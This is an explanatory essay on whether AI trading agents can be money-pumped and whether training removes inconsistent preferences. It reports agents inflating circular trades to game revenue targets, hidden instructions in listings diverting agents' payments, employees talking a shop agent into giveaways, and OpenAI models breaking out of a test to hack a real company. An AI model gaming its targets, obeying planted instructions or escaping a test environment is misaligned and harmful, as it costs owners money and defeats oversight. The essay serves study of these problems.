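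Neither firm lost money by swapping 30 kg of coffee for 30 kg of coffee, because each owed the other the same amount. The list of trades alone might look like a money pump, but each firm gained revenue, which was all its instructions told it to care about. An agent with perfectly consistent preferences for revenue would have done the same. If a broker had charged each firm $100 to arrange the exchange, the firms' owners would have been $100 poorer, but the agents would still have achieved their goal. Whether such trades count as a loss therefore depends on whether we judge them by the owner's goals or the agent's.

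In a second experiment, both roasters had to reach $8,000 of net income instead. Two copies of GPT-6 Astra each sold the other a kilogram of unroasted coffee for $12,000, about 1,700 times what it had cost. Each recorded the sale as profit and the kilogram it had bought as stock worth $12,000. The scheme cost one roaster sales, because it later turned away both retailers' orders to avoid using up its expensive kilogram. Such trades became rare when the simulation marked leftover stock down to market value at the end of the run.

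GPT-6 Astra always ran one of the roasters in these experiments, and Sugiura and colleagues varied the model that ran the other. They counted how many of three runs included a circular trade at an inflated price:

| Model running the other roaster | Revenue target | Income target, no revaluation | Income target, with revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
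| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 faced the same targets but refused to make the inflated trades, explaining in one run that the revenue would have no economic substance. Adding one sentence to the prompt that warned of an audit or prohibited fraud also stopped these trades. The agents then pursued their targets in legitimate ways, such as selling below cost, which can also look irrational to anyone who assumes that a firm wants profit.

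### Repairs the customer can't check

A mechanic usually knows whether a car needs a big repair or a small one, but the driver often doesn't. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated such markets with four copies of GPT-5.1 as experts and four as consumers. Each consumer was equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and earned $10 if an expert solved it, minus the price. A consumer who stayed out of the market got $1.60. The big repair cost the expert $6 and solved either problem, while the small one cost $2 and solved only small problems.

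In the version with the fewest rules, experts could do the small repair and charge for the big one. Experts instructed to maximise their own payoff almost always planned to do this. When the market lasted only one round, consumers avoided them. When it lasted 16 rounds, the experts lowered their prices, and from the fourth round almost all consumers bought repairs.

Many consumers would have made more money by never buying. When they could recognise individual experts from earlier rounds, the four consumers together made an average of $55, compared with the $102 they would have made without buying anything. They made $160 when they couldn't recognise anyone. With experts that had no stated goal, the pattern reversed, and consumers made $184 when they could recognise experts and $103 when they couldn't. Remembering which experts cheated them apparently does little to help consumers if they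 return to those experts whenever the price is low enough.

The consumers responded to prices and ignored the experts' incentives. In a one-round version where experts had to charge for the repair they did, experts with no stated goal charged an average of $4 for the small repair and $7 for the big one. They made $2 on a small repair and $1 on a big one, so they had a reason to do the small repair for everybody. A consumer who worked this out would expect to make $1 from a visit (half of $10, minus $4) and would stay at home, which paid $1.60. All the consumers went to an expert anyway. They avoided the self-interested experts, who charged an average of $5 and $9. Those experts made $3 on either repair and so had no reason to choose the wrong one, although many of them planned to cheat regardless.

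Consumers can incur these losses by misjudging what an expert will do, even if their preferences are consistent. The experts could exploit consumers by cheating, but they couldn't have run a money pump, because the consumers had nothing to swap back.

### Taking the first offer

Microsoft's simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), gave customers' agents more to choose from. These agents looked for restaurants or building contractors, while other agents represented the businesses. The largest market had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The models included GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and some smaller open models.

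A customer benefited only if the order met every requirement. For example, a customer who wants a $20 meal and live music, and would value that evening at $40, gains $20 if the restaurant has both but loses $20 if it has no music. When a search tool gave the agents the three best matches, some models came very close to the best possible result. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when they got more search results. Going from three results to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

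Part of the problem was that agents accepted the first offer they received 60–100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. This doesn't hurt the customer if all three offers are equally good, but a restaurant whose agent replies quickly could charge more than a slower competitor and still get the order.

Bansal and colleagues also tested dishonest advertising. They put fake awards, invented reviews, warnings of food poisoning at other restaurants and hidden instructions in businesses' descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and hidden instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. The researchers chose the tactics, so the businesses' agents didn't have to discover what worked. The customers' agents could only buy, so again they couldn't make a series of swaps that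 left them with what they started with.

Changing only the format of an offer can also lead to mistakes. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had models bid for items worth between $0 and $49 to them. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, so the best strategy was to bid exactly what the item was worth. In sealed bids, Gemma 3 27B bid an average of $5.30 too little. When the price rose step by step and the model only had to decide whether to stay in, the average error shrank to 30 cents, although the rules for who won and what they paid were the same. The paper's four main models were older ones chosen because they made mistakes, and more capable models were already close to the best strategy. Bidding too little makes an agent miss things worth buying, but it doesn't drain the agent's money.

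### A shop in an office

In 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Employees could message the agent, nicknamed Claudius, to request products and propose any deal they liked. They talked it into handing out many discount codes and giving away items, including a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days. It also did not accept an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that it could have bought online for $15.

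Claudius's trade in metal cubes came closest to a money pump. Claudius quoted prices without checking costs, then bought many cubes to sell for less than it paid. If it bought a cube for $100 and sold it for $80, it would again have no cube, but $20 less. If it knew both prices and cared only about money, its preferences would be circular, because it would prefer the cube to $100, $80 to the cube, and $100 to $80.

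But a simpler explanation is that Claudius hadn't found out what the cubes cost. It may also have wanted to please its customers, in which case it got something it valued for its $20. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock, and it had to research prices and delivery times before giving a quote. Losing weeks largely disappeared. This fits the explanation that Claudius had sold at a loss partly because it lacked information, but so much changed at once that we can't tell how much each change contributed.

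Some employees then tried to buy gold bars below market value. One employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for its new AI manager. Anthropic later let reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* try, and they also found ways to get things for free. These people were inventive, had plenty of time and could propose anything. Yet the tricks that Anthropic describes are requests, false claims and one-off bargains, and none of them takes an agent through a cycle of trades.

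AI competitors have used similar methods in simulations by Andon Labs, the company that helped set up the shop. Futurism reports that in a contest between agents running vending machines, Claude sold chocolate bars to desperate competitors at a large markup and directed competitors to expensive suppliers. In a later contest, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. The newer single-agent version also includes adversarial suppliers, designed to take advantage of the agent, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page.

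### Agents that trade for people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested a market in which agents represented both buyers and sellers. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and then an agent traded for each of them with a $100 budget. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, without asking anyone for approval. One agent bought an employee the same model of snowboard he already owned.

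In parallel versions of the market, Anthropic gave some people the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. These are large differences, since the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

People whose agents got worse prices didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, participants rated Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05. An owner who doesn't notice a loss has no reason to correct the agent, whatever caused the loss. But Haiku got worse prices because it bargained less well, and Anthropic didn't set up the market to be especially adversarial, so the trial provides little evidence about how often someone would try to money-pump such an agent.

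### Betting on real events

Prediction markets are more competitive. Cheng, Liu and Long (2026), in *PolyBench*, showed seven models news and prices from Polymarket during one week in February 2026, let them choose bets, and worked out what each bet would have earned at the prices then on offer:

| Model | Average confidence | Bets that won | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 86% | 62% | 17.6% |
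| Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 75% | 6.2% |
| Trinity Large | 87% | 43% | −9.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84% | 54% | −11.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 86% | 59% | −12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84% | 58% | −17.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 81% | 43% | −25.2% |

Gemini won more of its bets than MiMo but made less money, because a winning ticket bought for 90 cents earns only 10 cents, while one bought for 5 cents earns 95. Returns on such long shots vary widely, and some of the winning bets returned more than 1,000%, so luck may account for much of both profits.

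All seven models were overconfident, which is a mistake about the world, like Sam's belief about the coin, rather than an inconsistency. The models also labelled some of their bets as arbitrage. A true arbitrage can't lose money, but six of the seven models lost money on these bets, and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 35.4%.

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade. After 57 days on Kalshi, the models had lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. On Polymarket, where they started four weeks later, the average loss was 1.1%. The models chose from a fixed list of markets on Kalshi but could search for their own on Polymarket. This suggests that the same agents can get very different results depending on the offers they see, although the shorter trading period on Polymarket may also explain part of the difference.

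An agent that kept changing its mind could lose money in a way that resembles a money pump. Suppose it buys 3,000 tickets at 50 cents each, then sells them an hour later for 48 cents each, leaving it with no tickets and $60 less. If it sold because of news, it had updated its beliefs. If nothing had changed except the answer the model happened to give, it lost $60 through its own inconsistency, even though nobody was trying to exploit it. To tell these cases apart, we would have to compare each trade with what the agent knew at the time.

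Arora and Malpani (2026), in *PredictionMarketBench*, found that naive trading can lose money through transaction costs and failed bets. In a small preliminary test, *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) improved results considerably without changing the forecasting model, by adding rules for which bets to take, how much to stake and how to limit risk.

### How many of the losses were money pumps

Sorted by their most likely cause, the losses in these studies look like this:

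| Cause | Examples |
|---|---|
| Circular preferences | No clear case |
| Inconsistent probabilities | No clear case |
| Persuasion | Claudius's discounts and free items |
| False or missing information | Fake reviews and awards, hidden instructions, dishonest repairs, the second snowboard |
| Poor pricing or bargaining | Metal cubes, Haiku's deals, the coffee farmers |
| Overconfident forecasts | Losing bets in PolyBench |
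| Order effects | Taking the first restaurant's offer |

None of the losses is clearly a money pump in the strict sense. The metal cube trades fit the pattern of one, but circular preferences probably weren't the cause. The $1,000 coffee doesn't fit at all, since the agents got what they wanted.

This is what we would expect if Bales is right that most exploitation takes other forms. Easier methods of exploitation are a likelier explanation than consistent preferences, since Chawla and colleagues found circular preferences in every model they tested. An employee who wants a cheap tungsten cube can ask for a discount in one message, while a money pump takes several trades and some knowledge of the agent's preferences. If models become as hard to fool as Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in Microsoft's market, exploiters may have more reason to look for money pumps.

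The count is weaker evidence about how often pumps would occur if agents traded more freely. A pump was impossible in the repair and restaurant markets. CoffeeBench allowed one, but its agents had their full trading history or a summary of it, and could keep notes. The live trials were also small. Project Deal involved $4,000, and Zhang and colleagues' agents started with $60,000 on Kalshi. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes an AI-run fleet that had just seven real vending machines by that month. A trick that works on one agent in ten thousand would probably not have turned up.

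### What would make agents easier to pump

Copies of a model tend to share its weaknesses. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran markets in which 20 copies of the same model traded an asset worth 14 units of cash. Copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept the price close to 14, while copies of GPT-3.5 pushed it steadily up. An outsider who knew the asset's value could have sold it to any of the 20 GPT-3.5 copies for more than it was worth.

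For the same reason, one copy of a model may be bad at supervising another. Claudius's AI manager, which ran on the same model, approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Under this manager, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

Poor memory also makes agents easier to exploit. Claudius's return to discount codes shows how quickly an agent can stop applying a lesson, and Anthropic says that learning and memory were substantial problems in the first phase. But a good record isn't always enough to prevent losses. The consumers in Erlei and Meub's study could see all their earlier choices and payoffs, yet some groups kept paying for repairs that left them worse off than staying out of the market.

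Searching for inconsistent preferences to exploit is also cheap. In PolyBench, questions about 5,097 markets cost $1.34 with GPT-OSS-120B and $11.50 with Gemini 3 Flash, the most expensive model tested. At the lower rate, asking a model to choose between every pair from a list of 500 items would take 124,750 questions and cost about $33. If a million agents ran on that model, a money pump that took one cent from each would bring in $10,000. The exploiter would still have to reach those agents and persuade them to trade, which could cost far more than the questions.

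### What would make it harder

A limit on total spending protects an agent from losses better than a limit on the size of each position. Prediction Arena stopped agents from putting more than 15% of their account into any one market, and some still lost about 30% overall. A money pump that takes $1 at a time would never reach such a limit. In Project Deal, by contrast, an agent with $100 and nothing to sell could have lost at most $100, however many bad trades it made.

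Laws and rules can also protect agents that don't protect themselves. When Erlei and Meub made experts legally responsible for solving the consumer's problem, every consumer bought a repair that solved their problem, though experts still overcharged where they could. A similar rule against money pumps might let an agent's owner cancel a series of trades that returned the agent to the goods it started with, but honest traders would then have to worry about cancellations.

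Competition between sellers protects an agent only if the agent compares their offers, and the agents in Microsoft's market often didn't. An agent that nearly always accepts the first offer gets little benefit from having 300 businesses to choose from, and a seller that wants to exploit it only has to reply first. Making agents wait for several offers might restore some of this protection, provided that they can judge which offer is best.

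Human approval can stop a bad trade if the person knows something that the agent doesn't. Claudius and its manager were ready to sign a contract to buy a large amount of onions months later at a fixed price, until an employee told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. In the second phase, Claudius also had to check with a human before buying anything. But a person who approves one purchase at a time may miss a money pump, because each swap looks reasonable by itself. They would need to see the earlier trades and notice that the agent was about to pay for something it had just given up.

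## Whether training penalises inconsistency

Developers train an AI agent before anyone can trade with it, and training may penalise an agent whose choices lead it back to where it started. If it does, the agent could become consistent without meeting anyone who exploits it.

### Yudkowsky's argument and Byrnes's answer

Yudkowsky argued this in a comment on the 2018 post in which Shah objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function. The comment must date from after 21 July 2026, because it mentions an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed its models' responsibility that day, as Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*.

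Yudkowsky argues that strategies that run in circles get worse grades in almost any reinforcement learning environment that grades later outcomes, so training removes them. He thinks evolution works the same way, and that this is why most animals seem to rank their desires in daily life. Shah had pointed out that an agent could value one exact history, circular trades included. Yudkowsky answers that training would remove such a preference because the grades don't reward it.

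He offers the Hugging Face attack as evidence. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software, and the models broke out of the test and hacked a real company. A model that kept undoing its own steps could hardly have done that, so training can evidently produce consistency over a long series of actions towards one result. The attack is much weaker evidence of consistency in choices unrelated to it. The same models could still have circular preferences about pets, preferring a parrot to a cat, a cat to a dog and a dog to a parrot.

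Byrnes replied that the argument has two parts. The first, which coherence theorems support, is that agents effective at steering towards outcomes will act like utility maximisers. The second is that developers will keep training agents in ways that select for this. Byrnes finds the second part entirely reasonable. Developers already train agents this way, especially when they reward results that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. But the second part is a prediction about developers, which no theorem can establish, and Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky's earlier writing took it for granted.

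Another participant objected that "coherence arguments" had always included arguments like Yudkowsky's, but this is mostly a dispute about terminology. Shah had already accepted in the original post that nobody would build a robot that just twitches, while pointing out that this is a fact about the people who build robots.

In 2019, the researcher Wei Dai suggested making the argument more precise by counting two histories as the same outcome unless some optimisation process is likely to favour one over the other. A robot that twitches in one particular random sequence then can't count as getting exactly what it wants, because no training process favours that sequence over another. This answers Shah's objection, but it also means that a loop is a loss only if it changes something the training process scores.

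### How strongly training corrects a loop

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts many tasks and receives a score, called a reward, for each attempt, or episode. Training then makes the agent's choices in high-scoring episodes more likely. This corrects a loop only if the agent scores lower in episodes where it goes round the loop than in episodes where it doesn't, because training doesn't test for inconsistencies directly.

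The strength of the correction therefore depends on how often the agent meets the loop and how much the loop costs. The following calculation is an original illustration. Suppose that:

- *f* is the share of episodes in which the agent could go round the loop,
- *q* is the probability that it does so when it can, and
- *c* is the share of the reward that this costs.

The loop lowers the agent's expected reward by *f* × *c* × *q*. If going round costs 3% of the reward, an agent that stops doing it gains this much:

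| How often the agent meets the loop | Gain in expected reward |
|---|---|
| In every episode | 3% |
| In one episode per thousand | 3 in 100,000 |
| In one episode per million | 3 in 100 million |
| Never | 0 |

The push from training is even smaller if the agent nearly always makes the same choice. If a single adjustable number in the model controls *q* through the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve, the average push on that number is proportional to *f* × *c* × *q* × (1 − *q*). When *q* is almost 1, the push is almost zero, because an agent that nearly always goes round the loop rarely finds out what it would have scored otherwise.

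The loss from a rare loop can also be hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose scores vary by about 30% of the average reward for unrelated reasons, and the agent goes round the loop half the time it can. Detecting a 3% loss with reasonable confidence would take comparing about 800 episodes in which it went round with 800 in which it didn't. That requires 1,600 episodes if every episode offers the loop, but 1.6 billion if only one in a million does. The same noise affects training, even though training doesn't run statistical tests, and a few lucky episodes can push the agent towards the loop.

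Training may even preserve a rare loop if its cause is also useful. Suppose a mental shortcut causes the agent's one-in-a-million loop but also saves a little time in every episode, adding a thousandth of a percent to its reward. The gain is more than 300 times the loss, so if the agent can't have one without the other, it earns more reward by keeping both.

These figures are calculated as if each loop were a separate habit, so they probably understate how strongly training penalises inconsistency. A neural network uses the same parameters for many tasks, so an agent that learns from common loops never to pay for something it has just given up may avoid rare loops too. Experiments are needed to show how far such lessons carry over in AI agents. In experiments with people, some habits carried over and others didn't.

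### Loops that don't affect the score

Outcome-graded training scores an agent only on its final result. Suppose a coding agent renames a file, renames it again and then restores the original name. If the finished program passes its tests, the agent gets full marks. The loop lowers its score only if it makes the agent run out of time or money, or if the developer penalises each step.

Penalising each step would discourage pointless loops, but it would also discourage the agent from using steps to check its choices for consistency. Dai mentions AI researcher Eric Drexler's suggestion to make AI systems safer by optimising them to use little computing power. Such systems would often do better to tolerate an inconsistency than to use computation to remove it. Dai doubts that this would last, because computing keeps getting cheaper and a developer who stopped economising on it could gain a large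 advantage over competitors.

Some scores reward circular trading. The agents that sold each other coffee at $1,000 a kilogram were trying to reach a revenue target, and the sales counted towards it. Training them on revenue would have taught them to make more of these trades.

Training also fails to penalise many loops because they run across several episodes. In *Position: It's Time to Optimize for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of one user who asks whether the flavouring MSG is harmful and another who asks whether it is safe. A model that tends to agree with users may say yes to both. Both answers can earn a high reward because standard training methods score each answer separately and never compare them. A bettor can exploit the same lack of comparison by asking a model for related probabilities in separate conversations.

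Pres and colleagues accept that scoring answers separately can make them consistent if the training data are broad enough. They doubt that more data will be enough, because developers have already used much of the data they can easily obtain and models still contradict themselves.

### Training on forecasts

Scoring each reply separately does penalise inconsistency to some extent when a question has a correct answer. Suppose a model gives heads a 60% chance in one episode and tails a 60% chance in another, for the same coin flip, and its penalty is the squared gap between forecast and outcome. Whichever side the coin lands on, the two penalties are 0.16 and 0.36, an average of 0.26. Forecasting 50% both times would have given an average of 0.25, so the inconsistent model is certain to do worse, even though nobody has bet against it.

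But the extra penalty shrinks quickly as the inconsistency gets smaller. If the model assigns 51% both times, its penalty is only 0.0001 higher than if it had assigned 50%. An error one-tenth as large adds one-hundredth as much to the penalty, so this kind of training should remove big inconsistencies long before small ones.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, provide a direct test. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to forecast events, and rewarded it according to what happened. They did not reward consistency. They then ran the ten logical checks that Paleka and colleagues had designed, on questions about events as far ahead as 2028:

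| Kind of check | Change in violations, arbitrage measure | Change in violations, statistical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Two events both happening | −75% | −42% |
| One event implying another | −67% | −39% |
| All ten checks | −15% | −4% |

Outcome-graded training therefore reduced inconsistency, and by a lot on some checks, but the overall improvement was small. The model got worse on other checks, notably the one comparing an event with its opposite. That check tests about the simplest consistency rule there is, and a bettor could easily exploit violations of it. Better forecasting evidently doesn't fix every inconsistency, at least in a model of this size.

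Ajayi and colleagues' test offers a rougher comparison. It checks whether a model's preference for an outcome grows as the outcome gets better. GLM-4.5 scored 10.1% as a base model, before developers trained it to follow instructions and answer questions. The trained version scored more than 70%, with or without reasoning. Further training clearly made a large difference, but it combined several methods, so we can't credit the improvement to outcome grades. The base model may also have scored badly partly because it hadn't learned to answer this sort of question.

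### Choices that never came up in training

No developer can train an agent on every situation it might face. Dai gave this as one reason a highly optimised agent could still be inconsistent, since it may stop behaving coherently in situations very different from its training. He cited a related point by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor. If a new task resembles the training tasks, we should expect an agent to act as though it were maximising its expected score, since otherwise a different agent would have scored higher and training would have favoured that one. This reasoning does not apply if the new task is unlike the training tasks.

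Bales expects AI systems to be consistent mainly in situations they are likely to encounter, and the calculation above gives a reason. A loop that never appeared in training had no effect on the reward, so training did not directly penalise it. This holds however capable the agent is and however long it was trained.

However, Dai thinks an agent that learns from a broad enough range of situations might become an explicit maximiser of expected utility, meaning that it has a utility function and calculates with it. It could then keep maximising in situations it had never seen. But its values there might be very hard to predict, because training had tested them only in familiar situations. Dai thinks humans are a good example.

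Training may never have covered some decisions, such as whether to accept shutdown. In those cases, an agent that has learned separate habits for separate situations may choose inconsistently, while one that calculates with a utility function may be perfectly consistent and still make choices that nobody wanted. The developer couldn't use the agent's record in familiar situations to predict which would happen.

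### Training alone and training among rivals

A developer could make loops more common in training by adding other agents that profit from them. In *Agency and Coherence*, Udell points out that developers usually train models alone. A model trained alone is under some pressure to be coherent, but less than it would be among rivals that exploited its inconsistencies.

Udell also says that even the gentler pressure adds up with enough training. This is true for loops that the model sometimes encounters. But by the earlier calculation, a loop that appears in one episode per million takes about a million times as much training to receive the same total correction as a loop that appears in every episode.

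Training against rivals wouldn't necessarily make a model consistent either. In the live markets, people got what they wanted from AI agents mostly by asking for favours, making false claims and bargaining hard. A rival rewarded for the money it takes would probably find these methods first. The model would then learn to resist lies and bad prices, and training would penalise its circular preferences only once the easier methods had stopped working. If the rivals were copies of the model, they might also share its blind spots.

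An experimenter could measure how exploitative trading partners affect consistency by training some copies of a model alone and others with partners rewarded for taking the copies' money. Both groups would then be offered the same series of swaps, involving goods that neither had traded before. If the second group lost less because its preferences had become consistent, the effect of training would have carried over to new goods. But the group might instead lose less because it had learned to distrust every offer, in which case it would also turn down good trades.

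### Rewarding consistency directly

Developers can also penalise inconsistency directly, whether or not it lowers some other score. Andrews proposes making up choice problems, giving them to the model and penalising any inconsistency in its answers. The penalty depends only on how consistent the answers are with each other, so the developer doesn't need to know the right answers or choose the model's probabilities or utility function.

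He describes three penalties. One is arbitrage profit, and another is based on the budget score that Choi and colleagues used for Dutch adults.

The remaining penalty tests whether a single set of probabilities and a single utility function could explain all the model's bets. Suppose a model with $12 buys five tickets that pay if it rains, at $2 each, and two that pay if it stays dry, at $1 each. Later it has $120 and the prices have swapped, and it buys 20 rain tickets and 50 dry ones. The model passes the ordinary budget test because it couldn't have afforded its second purchase the first time. But both times it bought more of the ticket with the higher price. If it doesn't like risk for its own sake and values money equally in all weather, it must have thought rain more likely the first time and dry weather more likely the second.

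Andrews suggests using a second model to propose new problems, based on where the first has done badly. The developer could use this second model as an exploiting counterparty, making offers that the first would rarely get otherwise. If the second model found the loop that came up in one episode per million and put it into one episode per hundred, the expected loss would rise 10,000-fold, from 3 in 100 million to 3 in 10,000.

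Experiments suggest that training penalties can reduce inconsistency. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), training with a penalty for guaranteed betting profits removed the incoherence that the experiment measured and raised accuracy on facts to 84.8%, above that of a model trained without the penalty. One measure improved 193-fold. However, the training also included a separate term that rewarded accurate probabilities. When used alone, that term produced a meaningful share of the 193-fold improvement, because it already trained the model to give a statement and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%.

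Paleka and colleagues had found no such gain in accuracy when they adjusted a model's forecasts to be consistent after it had made them. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why training for coherence could improve accuracy without outside labels. They show that several self-improvement methods, including debate, amount to looking for the simplest set of behaviours in which each answer helps to predict the others. Coherence in this sense is broader than maximising expected utility, so the theory doesn't imply that a model trained this way would be immune to money pumps.

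There is also some evidence that training in consistent reasoning carries over to new tasks. Andrews cites work in which models learned from the predictions of a system that applies Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. The models became much better at updating and also did better on new tasks. Pres and colleagues hope that models trained on some consistency rules might learn to respect rules they were not trained on, just as models trained to follow some instructions learned to follow others. This would matter a great deal, because a developer can never list every loop.

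Consistency is a poor goal by itself. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Pres and colleagues worry that models might avoid contradicting themselves by becoming too cautious to say anything useful, or might rigidly repeat an answer when the context should change it. They recommend combining consistency training with rewards for being helpful and specific, or limiting how far the training can move a model from its earlier behaviour.

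The developer also has to decide which answers should agree. Andrews suggests giving the model one role for each batch of questions, such as a weather forecaster, and checking consistency only within that role. He would count contradictions between answers to different wordings of the same problem, which would discourage errors like those a remark about coffee or a phone battery can cause. But a model could be consistent in every role and still give different probabilities as a forecaster and as a financial adviser, so a trader who could choose its role could place opposing bets with the two.

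Some developers may not want to remove every inconsistency. Dai mentions a proposal by the computer scientist Peter Eckersley for AI systems that are unsure which moral theory is right. Such a system would pick a theory at random for each decision, which could easily lead to circular choices. Dai notes that this arrangement might not last, because the system could redesign itself to favour one theory while acting on it, or merge several theories as a compromise.

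Penalising inconsistency is a more immediate problem for Thornley's shutdown proposal, which relies on gaps in an AI's preferences. A model with no preference between two options may pick either one. If a developer asks about related options in separate conversations, where the model can't remember what it has turned down, its picks can form a circle. A penalty on circles would then push the model to fill in the gaps, even though the gaps would cause it no losses in a setting where it could keep track of its choices. To keep the gaps, a developer would have to let the model say it has no preference and exempt those answers from the penalty.
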